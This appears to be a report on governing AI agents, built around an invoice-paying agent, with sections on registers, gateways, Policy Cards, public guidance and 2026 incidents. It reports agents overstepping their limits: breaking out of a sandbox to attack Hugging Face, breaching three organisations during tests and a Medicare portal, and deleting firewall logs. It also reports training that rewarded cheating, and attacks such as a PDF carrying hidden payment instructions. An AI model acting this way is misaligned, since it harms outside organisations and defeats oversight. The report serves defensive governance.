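The time needed to review alerts depends on how often they arrive. The invoice agent handles 400 invoices a month and makes four calls for each, so it needs about six months to make 10,000 calls. Its manager would get about four alerts a week and could investigate each one. A software company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would get 109 alerts a day, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take more than five hours.

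*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors among the alerts to check whether the reader is still paying attention. The invoice company could add a harmless fake invoice every week or two and record whether the manager refuses it. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve.

### Three calls by the invoice agent

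The table compares the company's payment policy with an automated reviewer that has the same limits written in plain language.

| Employee's request | Proposed payment | Fixed rules | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay the paper supplier's invoice" | €320 to the paper supplier | Allow | Should allow |
| "Pay the landlord today, the director has approved it" | €7,500 to the landlord | Deny | Should deny, but might accept the claimed approval |
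| "What do we owe the paper supplier?" | €320 to the paper supplier | Allow | Should deny |

Both payments to the paper supplier use the same tool, account and amount. The fixed rules check only the payment, so they have to allow both or neither. The reviewer can tell them apart because it also has the employee's request.

In the landlord case, the reviewer's flexibility is a weakness. It is unclear whether the director approved the payment, and the reviewer could misjudge this. Misjudged consent was the main cause of the misses that Anthropic examined. The fixed rule compares €7,500 with the limit and ignores the rest of the message.

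The company can combine both by applying the fixed rules first and letting the reviewer only refuse more actions. A payment limit then still applies if the reviewer mistakenly allows a payment. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes such a combination for consumers. Fixed rules and a model check commands before Gemini runs them, another agent asks the user to confirm high-impact actions, and the user takes over the browser for some sensitive steps.

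Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with testers catching 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless the reviewer gets few requests and enough information to judge them. For example, a bill for paper that never arrived can comply with the rules and match an employee's request, so a manager needs the delivery note to spot the problem.

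## Governing agents inside an organisation

The company's payment rules and reviews cover only the agents it knows about. If someone in marketing connects another agent to the same bank account, the rules written for the invoice agent don't apply to it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls this unmanaged spread of agents "agent sprawl" in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A model's developer can't prevent it with better documentation, because they don't know which agents their customers build or whose passwords those agents use.

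### A register of agents

IMDA recommends a central system that issues every agent's identity and tracks its permissions. The invoice agent's entry might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which agent is it? | Invoice agent, version 3, with its own identifier and key |
| Who owns it? | The head of accounts; the IT team maintains it |
| Whose authority does it use? | Its own when an invoice arrives; limited by the employee's when an employee asks |
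| Which tools may it call? | Search, read, email and pay, but not delete |
| What does the company log? | Every tool call, approval and change of permissions |
| Who can withdraw its access? | The head of accounts, or the security team at any hour |

A named owner matters because several teams usually work on the same agent. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting system among four groups. A business owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate need, a risk team advises on controls, developers build and monitor it, and the employees who use it check each draft. If the head of accounts owns an invoice agent and leaves the company, the agent will continue to make payments, so somebody has to take over as its named owner.

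A register also goes out of date. ASD and its partner agencies recommend periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key it doesn't list. Suppose the register lists 12 agents, but the company's systems accepted keys from 15 in the past month. The three unlisted agents may be forgotten trials or may belong to an intruder. This comparison would still miss an agent that logs in with an employee's password, because the systems would record its actions as the employee's.

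### An agent's own account or a borrowed login

Suppose the finance director connects the invoice agent using her own login. Her account can make payments of up to €50,000, add suppliers to the supplier register and open the payroll files. The agent's task requires only payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers already in the register.

| Action | With the director's login | With the agent's own account |
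|---|---|---|
| Pay a listed supplier €320 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Add a supplier to the register | Succeeds | Fails |
| Open the payroll files | Succeeds | Fails |
| Name in the records | Finance director | Invoice agent, acting for the director |

A fraudulent PDF could contain instructions for the agent to add a new supplier and then pay it. If the harness's rules didn't block these steps, an agent using the director's login could complete both, and the records would attribute them to the director. With its own account, the agent couldn't add the supplier, even if the harness had no rule against it, because the supplier register would reject the change.

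A separate account helps only if its rights are narrow. ASD describes an invented procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's rights, and changes contracts and approves payments. The records attribute these actions to a trusted agent, which delays detection. Security specialists call this a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its wider rights for them. In another ASD scenario, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own account allows it.

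IMDA's remedy is a rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Combined with least privilege, this gives

permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ user's rights ∩ what the task needs

where ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. If a receptionist who may read invoices but not pay them asks the agent to pay the paper supplier, the payment fails the second condition. When an invoice arrives by email and starts the agent automatically, there is no user whose rights could limit it. The company then has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person.

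Many existing login systems are poorly suited to managing agents' permissions. According to IMDA, they typically give fixed permissions to one individual, while an agent may work for several people with different rights, or start other agents and pass tasks to them. ASD recommends that agents pass on authority only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

Credentials should also be short-lived, because a stolen password works until somebody changes it. A credential that covers one payment and expires after ten minutes limits what a thief can do. The systems that accept a credential must check it each time it is used. In a third ASD scenario, a customer support agent relies on saved authorisation decisions instead of a fresh check for each request, so an attacker can use sensitive account functions.

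### A gateway for approved MCP servers

An MCP gateway is software that sits between a company's agents and the servers that offer them tools. It gives the company one enforcement point for many agents. For a payment, it could work as follows:

1. The invoice agent sends its tool call to the gateway. The company's network blocks direct connections to other servers, so the agent has no other route.
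2. The gateway checks the agent's key against the register of agents.
3. It looks for the server and the tool on the list approved for this agent. The bank's server and its payment tool are both there.
4. It applies the rules for the call itself, such as the payment limit.
5. It adds the bank credential, which the agent never sees, and forwards the call.
6. It records the call and the result.

If a PDF contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the company's files to an unknown server, the gateway blocks the request at step 3. The list should identify servers by their exact address, because attackers can publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, which ASD calls "squatting".

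ASD also recommends approving particular versions of tools, since a tool may change after the company has reviewed it. The gateway can save each approved tool's description and block calls to the tool if the description changes. This check wouldn't detect new code behind an unchanged description, and the operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time.

An approved server can also deliver harmful content. The fraudulent PDF arrives through the email server, which the company has to approve. Tools that a model's developer runs on its own servers bypass the gateway, as do many agents built into purchased software. According to IMDA's case study, the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts such built-in agents to their own product by default. An agent inside a customer database could then work on customer records but couldn't act in the accounting system. MSD was also adding an enforcement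 layer at its gateway, and planned to finish it before allowing agents more autonomy.

### Logs and the withdrawal of access

A useful log entry for a payment records the agent and its version, the person or event that started the task, the tool and its arguments, the rule that applied, the approver and the result. At four calls per invoice, the invoice agent would produce 1,600 entries a month, few enough to search easily. Keeping the agent's full reasoning and everything it read takes far more space, and ASD warns that such material is often repetitive and makes important signals hard to find. This material also contains suppliers' bank details, so the log needs protection.

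ASD recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Otherwise an agent could erase the evidence of its own mistake, as the update agent did with the firewall logs.

When several agents handle one payment, separate logs may not show which one caused an error. One agent might read the wrong amount, a second accept it and a third pay it. A shared task number on every entry would let an investigator follow the amount back to the first agent.

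To withdraw access, the company disables the agent's account at the gateway and at the bank. Short-lived credentials also help. If each lasts ten minutes, the agent loses access within ten minutes after the company stops issuing them, even at a bank that doesn't check for cancelled credentials.

### The invoice agent from request to retirement

1. **Request.** The head of accounts describes the task and the data it needs. ASD recommends considering simpler solutions first. An ordinary program could pay every invoice that exactly matches an order, which would leave only the irregular ones for an agent.
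2. **Risk assessment.** The company rates each action separately. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, asks how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. A mistaken file search does little harm, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.
3. **Registration.** The company enters the agent in the register, names its owner, creates its account and approves its tools.
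4. **Trial.** The agent only reads invoices for the first month. It then drafts payments for a person to make, and later makes small payments itself. ASD recommends this kind of gradual increase in access and autonomy.
5. **Operation.** The owner reviews the logs and checks whether the agent still needs all of its permissions. The IT team repeats the tests after any change to the model, tools or instructions.
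6. **Suspension.** If the agent pays the wrong account, the security team disables it. An employee then has to check which payments have left the bank before completing or cancelling the rest.
7. **Retirement.** The company cancels the agent's keys, stops forwarding invoices to it, deletes its notes on suppliers and keeps the logs. It marks the register entry as retired instead of erasing it, because an auditor may later ask who approved a payment.

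Before the last step, the company should check whether other agents depend on this one. If a budgeting agent reads the invoice agent's reports, it might treat missing reports as a month without spending.

### The ten sections of a Policy Card

A register entry is too short to hold all of an agent's rules. In October 2025 Mavračić proposed the *Policy Card*, a structured file of these rules that both people and software can read. Each card belongs to one deployed agent, so two agents that use the same model can have different cards. The last column below shows what the company might enter.

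| Section | Contents | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, version, owner and dates | Version 1.2.0, owned by the head of accounts |
| `scope` | Use, people affected and jurisdictions | Payments to suppliers in the EU |
| `applicable_policies` | Relevant laws and internal policies | The company's payment policy |
| `controls` | Rules for actions, and exceptions | Payment limits |
| `obligations` | Steps the agent must always take | Notify the supplier of each payment |
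| `monitoring` | What to log, warning signs, how long to keep records and how often to review them | Alert when a supplier's bank details change |
| `kpis_thresholds` | Performance targets, and failures that trigger an immediate review | Any payment to an unlisted supplier |
| `change_management` | Who may change the card and how to reverse a change | Two people must sign |
| `assurance_mapping` | Links to clauses in outside standards | The ISO/IEC 42001 clause on evaluating performance |
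| `references` | Related documents | The model's system card and the company's test results |

Each rule in the `controls` section has a subject (who acts), an action, a resource (what the action affects), a condition and an effect. The effect can be to allow the action, deny it or require escalation, usually to a person. A rule can also list the evidence that the system must record. The company's rule for medium-sized payments could be:

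- **Identifier:** AR-INV-ESCALATE-MEDIUM
- **Subject:** invoice agent
- **Action:** initiate_payment
- **Resource:** supplier invoice
- **Condition:** supplier_in_register == true AND order_matched == true AND amount > 500 AND amount <= 5000
- **Effect:** require_escalation
- **Evidence required:** invoice number, order number, delivery note, approver's identity and time of approval

If the caterer's €2,400 bill matched an order, it would meet the condition, and a manager would have to approve it. The company's own software, not the model, has to supply the value of `order_matched`.

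An exception overrides a rule for a limited time. It must include the approver's name, a justification and a duration. For example, if the company's rules deny payments above €5,000, the finance director could allow one €7,500 payment to the landlord within a day. Mavračić's format accepts any duration written as a whole number followed by m, h, d or y, even "99y", so the approver still has to choose a sensible period. Software that always applies denials first, as Claude Code does, would still block the payment unless the company also wrote the exception into the denial's condition.

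### What Mavračić validated

Mavračić wrote example cards for a bank's payment agent, a clinical triage assistant and a military planning assistant. A validator checks that a card has the required format and that its sections agree. For example, a card can't expire before it takes effect, and the company must keep logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. These checks can catch an incomplete card, but not a mistyped amount, such as €5,000 where the policy says €500. The paper reports no results from a deployed agent.

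The banking card shows what such checks can miss. One of its published rules allows payments of up to £2,000 to existing payees if the risk scores are low. Another escalates first-time payments of £1,000 or more, along with various risky cases, and a third denies payments with serious warning signs, such as a match on a sanctions list. A low-risk first-time payment of £500 matches none of these rules, and the paper gives no default for it, so the bank would have to set one at the enforcement point.

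The same card sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that end in a breach of policy. For the invoice agent, which makes 400 payments a month, that would be four breaches a month. A control that reliably blocked forbidden payments would bring the figure close to zero, so the target suggests that the rules won't always be enforced. The card also sets a 90-day retention period for logs, which may be too short for invoices because a supplier might take four months to complain about a missing payment.

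Mavračić describes two ways to apply a card. Software such as a gateway can check each action against the rules, or the agent can read the card and enforce the rules on itself. The second way doesn't block any actions, and neither does a payment limit written in the model's instructions. IMDA advises companies to use access controls that prevent the agent from calling a forbidden tool, rather than rely on prompts.

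A company's card can block payments only if the company turns its rules into a form that software can execute. Mavračić leaves the translation into existing policy languages to future work. Without executable rules, the card only states a requirement, and the company can find the agent's breach in a log only after the money has gone.

### Public guidance for deployers

Government guidance on agents appeared quickly in 2026. Singapore launched its framework on 22 January (digital ministry MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance it had written with ASD and four other agencies.

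| Document | Status | Main requests to organisations |
|---|---|---|
| ASD and partners, May 2026 | Advice from six agencies in five countries | Separate identities, narrow rights, approved tools, logs, human approval of high-impact actions |
| IMDA, version 1.5, 2026 | Voluntary framework | Limit risks in advance, assign responsibility, test and monitor agents, train users |
| NIST's work on agent identity, from February 2026 | Still collecting comments | None yet |
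| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Voluntary international standard for AI in general | Maintain a management system for AI |

ASD and its partners are more cautious than IMDA, recommending agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this means the invoice agent could find and read some invoices but not pay them. Yet they also recommend human approval where errors would be serious, which would be unnecessary if agents never did anything risky. IMDA includes payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring approval, but it also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount. The company's plan to let the agent pay up to €500 without approval fits the second arrangement.

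Companies in Singapore don't have to follow the framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. A company that buys its agent therefore needs information from the seller. IMDA suggests asking for separate identity tokens for each agent, access keys with limited scope and logs of tool calls. If the seller can't provide them, the company can restrict what the agent may access.

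The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked organisations how they use agents, which standards they rely on, and how to identify, authorise and audit agents. It received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) still invites comments on the project's scope on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now calls the systems "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence".

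A NIST post based on the responses describes many of the weak practices around agents as problems that have troubled identity management for decades. Shared passwords and forgotten accounts are familiar examples. The company can therefore start with the controls it already uses for staff and software accounts, without waiting for a standard on agents.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation as a whole. Mavračić compares it to ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 27001 for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 requires procedures for analysing the organisation's circumstances, planning its operations and continually evaluating performance, but it doesn't prescribe a technical format for an agent's rules. An auditor could confirm that the company reviews its agents every quarter without learning whether the invoice agent's payment limit works.

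### Evidence on adoption and incidents

IMDA's case studies show that some large organisations have begun to govern agents in this way. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those at the middle levels get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may also need a review by the company's technical architects. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth, but they start only when a fixed workflow triggers them, and people make the final decisions. These companies chose to share their methods with a regulator, so their practices are weak evidence of how common such controls are elsewhere.

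Dayos gives the most detailed figures, though it sells the platform on which it built its agent. It reports that the agent handles 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos also claims to have replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and to save $121,000 a year in licence fees. These figures are about speed and cost. Dayos reviews a sample of the automated requests every two weeks, but the case study doesn't include an error rate.

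ASD's guidance explains how attacks could succeed and which controls should stop them, but neither it nor IMDA's case studies of MSD, Dayos and Bank of Singapore measures how much those controls reduce incidents. The case for separate accounts and narrow rights therefore rests mainly on how they work. An agent whose account lacks permission to edit the supplier register can't edit it, whatever the model outputs. The benefits of registers, named owners and regular reviews are less certain, because they depend on people keeping the records current and acting on what they find.

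Comparing incident counts from before and after a company adopts these measures could be misleading, because better logs also reveal more mistakes. Suppose a company's agents make 20 wrong payments in a year and it notices 2. The next year, with proper logs, they make 10 and it notices 8. Recorded incidents have quadrupled even though errors have halved.

A fairer test would introduce the same violations into two groups of agents, only one of which is subject to the new controls. Testers could try an expired key, an unapproved server and a payment to an unlisted supplier, and count how many succeed in each group. The company could run this test before extending a gateway to all its agents, though the result would cover only the violations the testers had thought of.

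## Whether governance instruments keep pace with capability

Model cards date from 2018, but most of the instruments written for agents are only a year or two old. One explanation for this order is that each rise in capability calls for new instruments. The argument has three premises:

1. A new capability makes possible a kind of harm that existing instruments do not cover.
2. Someone then introduces an instrument that covers it.
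3. The older instruments remain necessary.

If all three are true, instruments accumulate over time, and what matters most is how long each gap stays open.

### A chronology of capabilities and instruments

| Period | Capabilities | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Models for one task, such as detecting smiles | Access control, already decades old; model cards (2018) |
| 2020–2022 | General text models, such as GPT-3 (2020) | Meta's system cards for ranking (2022) |
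| 2023 | GPT-4 (March); structured tool calls through OpenAI's programming interface (June) | GPT-4's system card (March); safety frameworks from Anthropic (September) and OpenAI (December) |
| 2024 | Computer use by Anthropic's Claude (October) | EU AI Act; Model Context Protocol |
| 2025 | Software tasks that take a person several hours | Progent, autonomy levels and Policy Cards; California's SB 53 signed (September) |
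| 2026 | Software tasks that take a person 16 hours or more | SB 53 in force and Singapore's framework for agents (January); guidance on agents from ASD and partners (May); automated review as Claude Code's default |

The first premise fits tool calls well. Once a model can call a payment tool, a hidden instruction in a PDF can cost a company money, and no benchmark score or model card shows whether the company's agent would make the payment. But some protection already existed, because the company's bank could cap payments from the account before any agent had access to it.

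The evidence that governance instruments lag behind capability is mixed. Progent and Policy Cards came about two years after tool calls, but GPT-4's system card came out with the model. OpenAI described Critical cyber capability in April 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra reached it, but did not specify the required safeguards. Model cards were created because some software worked worse for some groups of people, rather than in response to a new capability.

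Some gaps also last a long time. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats for documenting AI systems, data and models, but found none for agents comparable to the agent cards in their own Index and its 2024 predecessor. Yet 24 of the 30 agents in the Index were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Policy Cards, introduced in October 2025, partly fill this gap, but they set rules for an agent rather than report how well it is protected.

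The third premise holds better for kinds of instrument than for individual ones. Disclosure laws rely on safety frameworks, which rely on evaluations, so the newer instruments depend on the older ones. But particular tests become less useful over time. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after publishing it. Developers also withdraw commitments. While capabilities were rising quickly, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.

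### Rival explanations

Access control is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described least privilege and *complete mediation*, the principle that a system should check every attempt to access anything. A €500 limit on an agent's payments resembles the limit on an employee's company card. Permission rules for agents may therefore come more from ordinary security practice than from any new capability.

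Christodorescu and colleagues agree that the principles are old but argue that they do not transfer easily. Conventional security relies on a small trusted core that always behaves the same way. A processor, for example, can block anything stored in memory marked as data from running. In an agent, the model often becomes part of this core, even though the same prompt can produce different outputs. They also compare agents with web browsers, which load code from untrusted sources. Browsers can identify the address each script came from and confine what it can do, while agents lack equally dependable ways to do either with the instructions they read. Capability therefore explains the adaptations better than it explains the principle itself. Progent writes a new policy for each task because the agent can attempt tasks that nobody listed in advance, which was not true of older business software.

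Incidents can also lead to new governance instruments. Australia announced an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. But ASD published guidance on the security of model harnesses on 13 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so the attack cannot have prompted the guidance.

Customers want agents that connect to their software cheaply, which helps explain the spread of MCP. They also dislike approving hundreds of harmless commands, which helps explain automated review. Competition can strengthen or weaken governance. A developer may publish a detailed system card because its rivals do, but Anthropic cited its rivals' conduct as a reason for weakening its policy. The argument from capability gives no reason to expect a commitment to weaken as models become more dangerous.

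### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Dates alone rarely show which explanation is correct, because capabilities, incidents and sales all grew in 2025 and 2026. But each explanation predicts something the others do not.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Capability | Instruments appear soon after a capability, even in places without an incident |
| Older security practice | Companies apply the same rules to agents as to ordinary programs and staff accounts |
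| Incidents | New rules cluster in the months after an incident, mainly in the country or company it affected |
| Customers | Controls appear first in products for banks and other demanding buyers |
| Competition | Costly commitments weaken as rivals catch up |

Singapore launched its framework for agents in January 2026, before any of the breaches described below, which suggests that incidents of that kind did not prompt it. The framework could have been a response to agents' capabilities or to companies that wanted advice. Australia's plans for a regulator are consistent with a response to incidents. Two countries are too few to support a general conclusion.

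Dated drafts would be better evidence of whether capability or incidents drive new instruments. If a draft included a rule about agents before a breach, the breach can at most have sped up the rule's adoption. Researchers could also compare companies whose agents have the same abilities but whose customers differ. A pause in capability growth would also help, because new instruments should become rarer if capability drives them, but not if incidents do.

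### Time horizons against legislative calendars

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, roughly measures how fast capability has grown. The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), published before METR lowered its values for recent models in March.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
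| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | At least 16 hours |

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about 274-fold, or just over eight doublings in three years, one every 4.4 months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, so the true figure for Mythos Preview may be much higher, and these measurements cannot show whether growth has since sped up or slowed.

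If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The next table applies this formula to several instruments, with d = 4.4. It assumes the trend continued beyond the point where METR could measure it.

| Instrument | Period | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually published with the model | 0 | None |
| Singapore's framework | First version to version 1.5, January to May 2026 | 4 | 2-fold |
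| California's SB 53 | Working group's report to start, June 2025 to January 2026 | 7 | 3-fold |
| NIST's work on agent identity | February 2026 to November 2026, still collecting comments | 9 | 4-fold so far |
| New York's RAISE Act | First signature to start, December 2025 to January 2027 | 12 | 7-fold |
| EU AI Act | Entry into force to enforcement for general-purpose models, August 2024 to August 2026 | 24 | 44-fold |

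The results depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's January estimates were 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Over the EU's 24 months, the first implies nearly 300-fold growth and the second 13-fold.

An instrument that is slow to arrive can still be up to date. Rules that depend on a level of capability, such as a list of tests or a detailed specification of safeguards, become outdated quickly. The invoice agent's payment limit does not, because it blocks a payment of €7,500 whether the agent's model has a horizon of three minutes or 16 hours. A legal duty on developers to follow their own frameworks also stays relevant, although the frameworks themselves may need frequent revision.

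Security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, according to RIMPA (2026), a records management association. But the measures they recommend are familiar. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* lists fewer access paths, faster repair of known flaws, replacement or isolation of old systems, stricter logins and rehearsed plans for incidents. AI mainly changes how fast organisations have to carry these out.

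### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had a safety framework, filters and automated review for its products, monitors that read models' chains of thought, and a sandbox it had tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not used its product safeguards or the monitors on the evaluation involved. The sandbox was therefore the only barrier between the agents and the internet, and it failed.

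The documents and laws also had little bearing on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the High level only before release, and California's law likewise did not require a public transparency report on the model.

Better monitoring alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had some of the evidence in time. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that access was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

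OpenAI later tested what its ordinary safeguards would have done. With ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This second claim is weaker evidence about future incidents because OpenAI used what it had learned from the attack to make its monitors better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour.

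OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also isolated risky work more strictly and set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These changes mostly extend existing safeguards to internal work.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warnings from May, so the analysis cannot settle why the company took so long to react.

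### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, the first in April. The incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

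Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that protect its public products to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Testing without them is safe only if the test environment is sealed off. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, both mistakenly believed it had no internet access. The models were told the same, so they mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise.

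The models' safety training still applied, but its results were uneven. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison and do not establish that newer models behave better.

Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so their security had neither kept the models out nor detected them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

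Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first evidence. It then promised broader monitoring of test records and stricter checks on suppliers, and began discussing an outside review with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

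### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its task was to research medical spending, not to test security, so a rule that applied only to cybersecurity evaluations would not have covered it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

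The Australian government had already told agencies, in an advisory under its Protective Security Policy Framework, that consistent basic security remained their most effective defence against risks from frontier AI, but this advice did not protect an agency whose portal still had a serious flaw.

News of the breach travelled slowly:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, up to 54 days after it happened.
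- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **Nine days after the email:** The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach.

OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify the agency after documenting the breach. California's law allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but this breach probably did not meet the law's narrow definition of one, and a report would have gone to California's authorities instead of Australia's. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after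 OpenAI breach*.

In September the Australian government told departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of an AI review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting, a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and legislation in 2027, but these are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review asks officials to consider reporting requirements but does not create a duty or set a start date.

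All three cases show that the first premise of the capability argument needs changing. Both companies had suitable safeguards but did not apply them to the work in question. This gap in coverage was old, but it became dangerous once models could break into other organisations' systems.

### Why stacked safeguards can fail together

Companies often respond to an incident by adding another check. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail on the same cases. Suppose the invoice agent has three checks, each of which misses 10% of fraudulent invoices. If the checks fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of fraudulent invoices get past all three.

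Now suppose that a shared weakness defeats all three checks in 5% of cases. Each check still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases it must miss about 5.3%. With m for each check's miss rate, s for the share of cases in which the weakness defeats every check, and n for the number of checks, the joint miss rate is

s + (1 − s) × ((m − s)/(1 − s))ⁿ

assuming that the checks fail independently whenever the shared weakness is absent.

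| Number of checks | Joint miss rate, independent failures | Joint miss rate, shared weakness in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Out of 1,000 fraudulent invoices, about 50 would get past three checks, instead of 1. A fourth check with the same weakness would stop almost none of those 50. If the company replaced the third check with one that also misses 10% but fails independently of the other two, only about 5 of the 1,000 would get through.

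The 2026 incidents and the market for agents suggest several weaknesses that checks could share:

- **One decision switches off several safeguards.** Anthropic's filters and monitoring were both off during its tests, for the same reason.
- **Everyone relies on the same false belief.** Anthropic, Irregular and the models all worked on the assumption that the test environment was sealed.
- **The checks use similar models.** Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An agent and its reviewer from the same family may misread the same invoice.
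- **The checks use the same evidence.** A manager who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice cannot correct a mistake in the summary.

The 5% is invented, and the real figure will differ between companies. A company can estimate its own by running all its checks on the same test cases and recording each check's result. In this example, the second check misses 10% of all cases but 53% of those the first check missed, which testing each check on its own would not reveal.

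A payment limit in ordinary software is less likely to share a language model's weaknesses, because it does not interpret the invoice. It can still share some of them. For example, if someone adds a fraudster to the supplier register, the payment limit and the automated reviewer may both accept the payment.

### Developers' models or deployment

People who agree that agents need more safeguards can disagree about where to focus. One side would focus on the models and the companies that train them. A few developers supply most agents, so one improvement in training can reach thousands of deployers, including small firms without security staff. Better training also protects outsiders from careless deployers. Hugging Face and Services Australia, for example, had no say in how OpenAI configured its agents.

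Those who favour deployment reply that training can only make bad behaviour less likely, so deployers still need limits outside the model. Only the invoice company knows that a €7,500 payment is unusual for it, and it can set a limit without waiting for a better model.

Supporters of work on models can reasonably reply that deployers may not know which limits to set. Deployers can easily write a payment limit, but they would struggle to list everything a research agent may do on the internet. Their rules also leave much to the model's judgment when the task is open-ended. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, and a model that did only what it had permission to do would not have caused a breach.

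The 2026 incidents do not clearly support either side, because the developers were also running the agents. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. OpenAI blamed both missing safeguards and training that had reinforced attempts to cheat, and it is now changing both the training and the monitoring.

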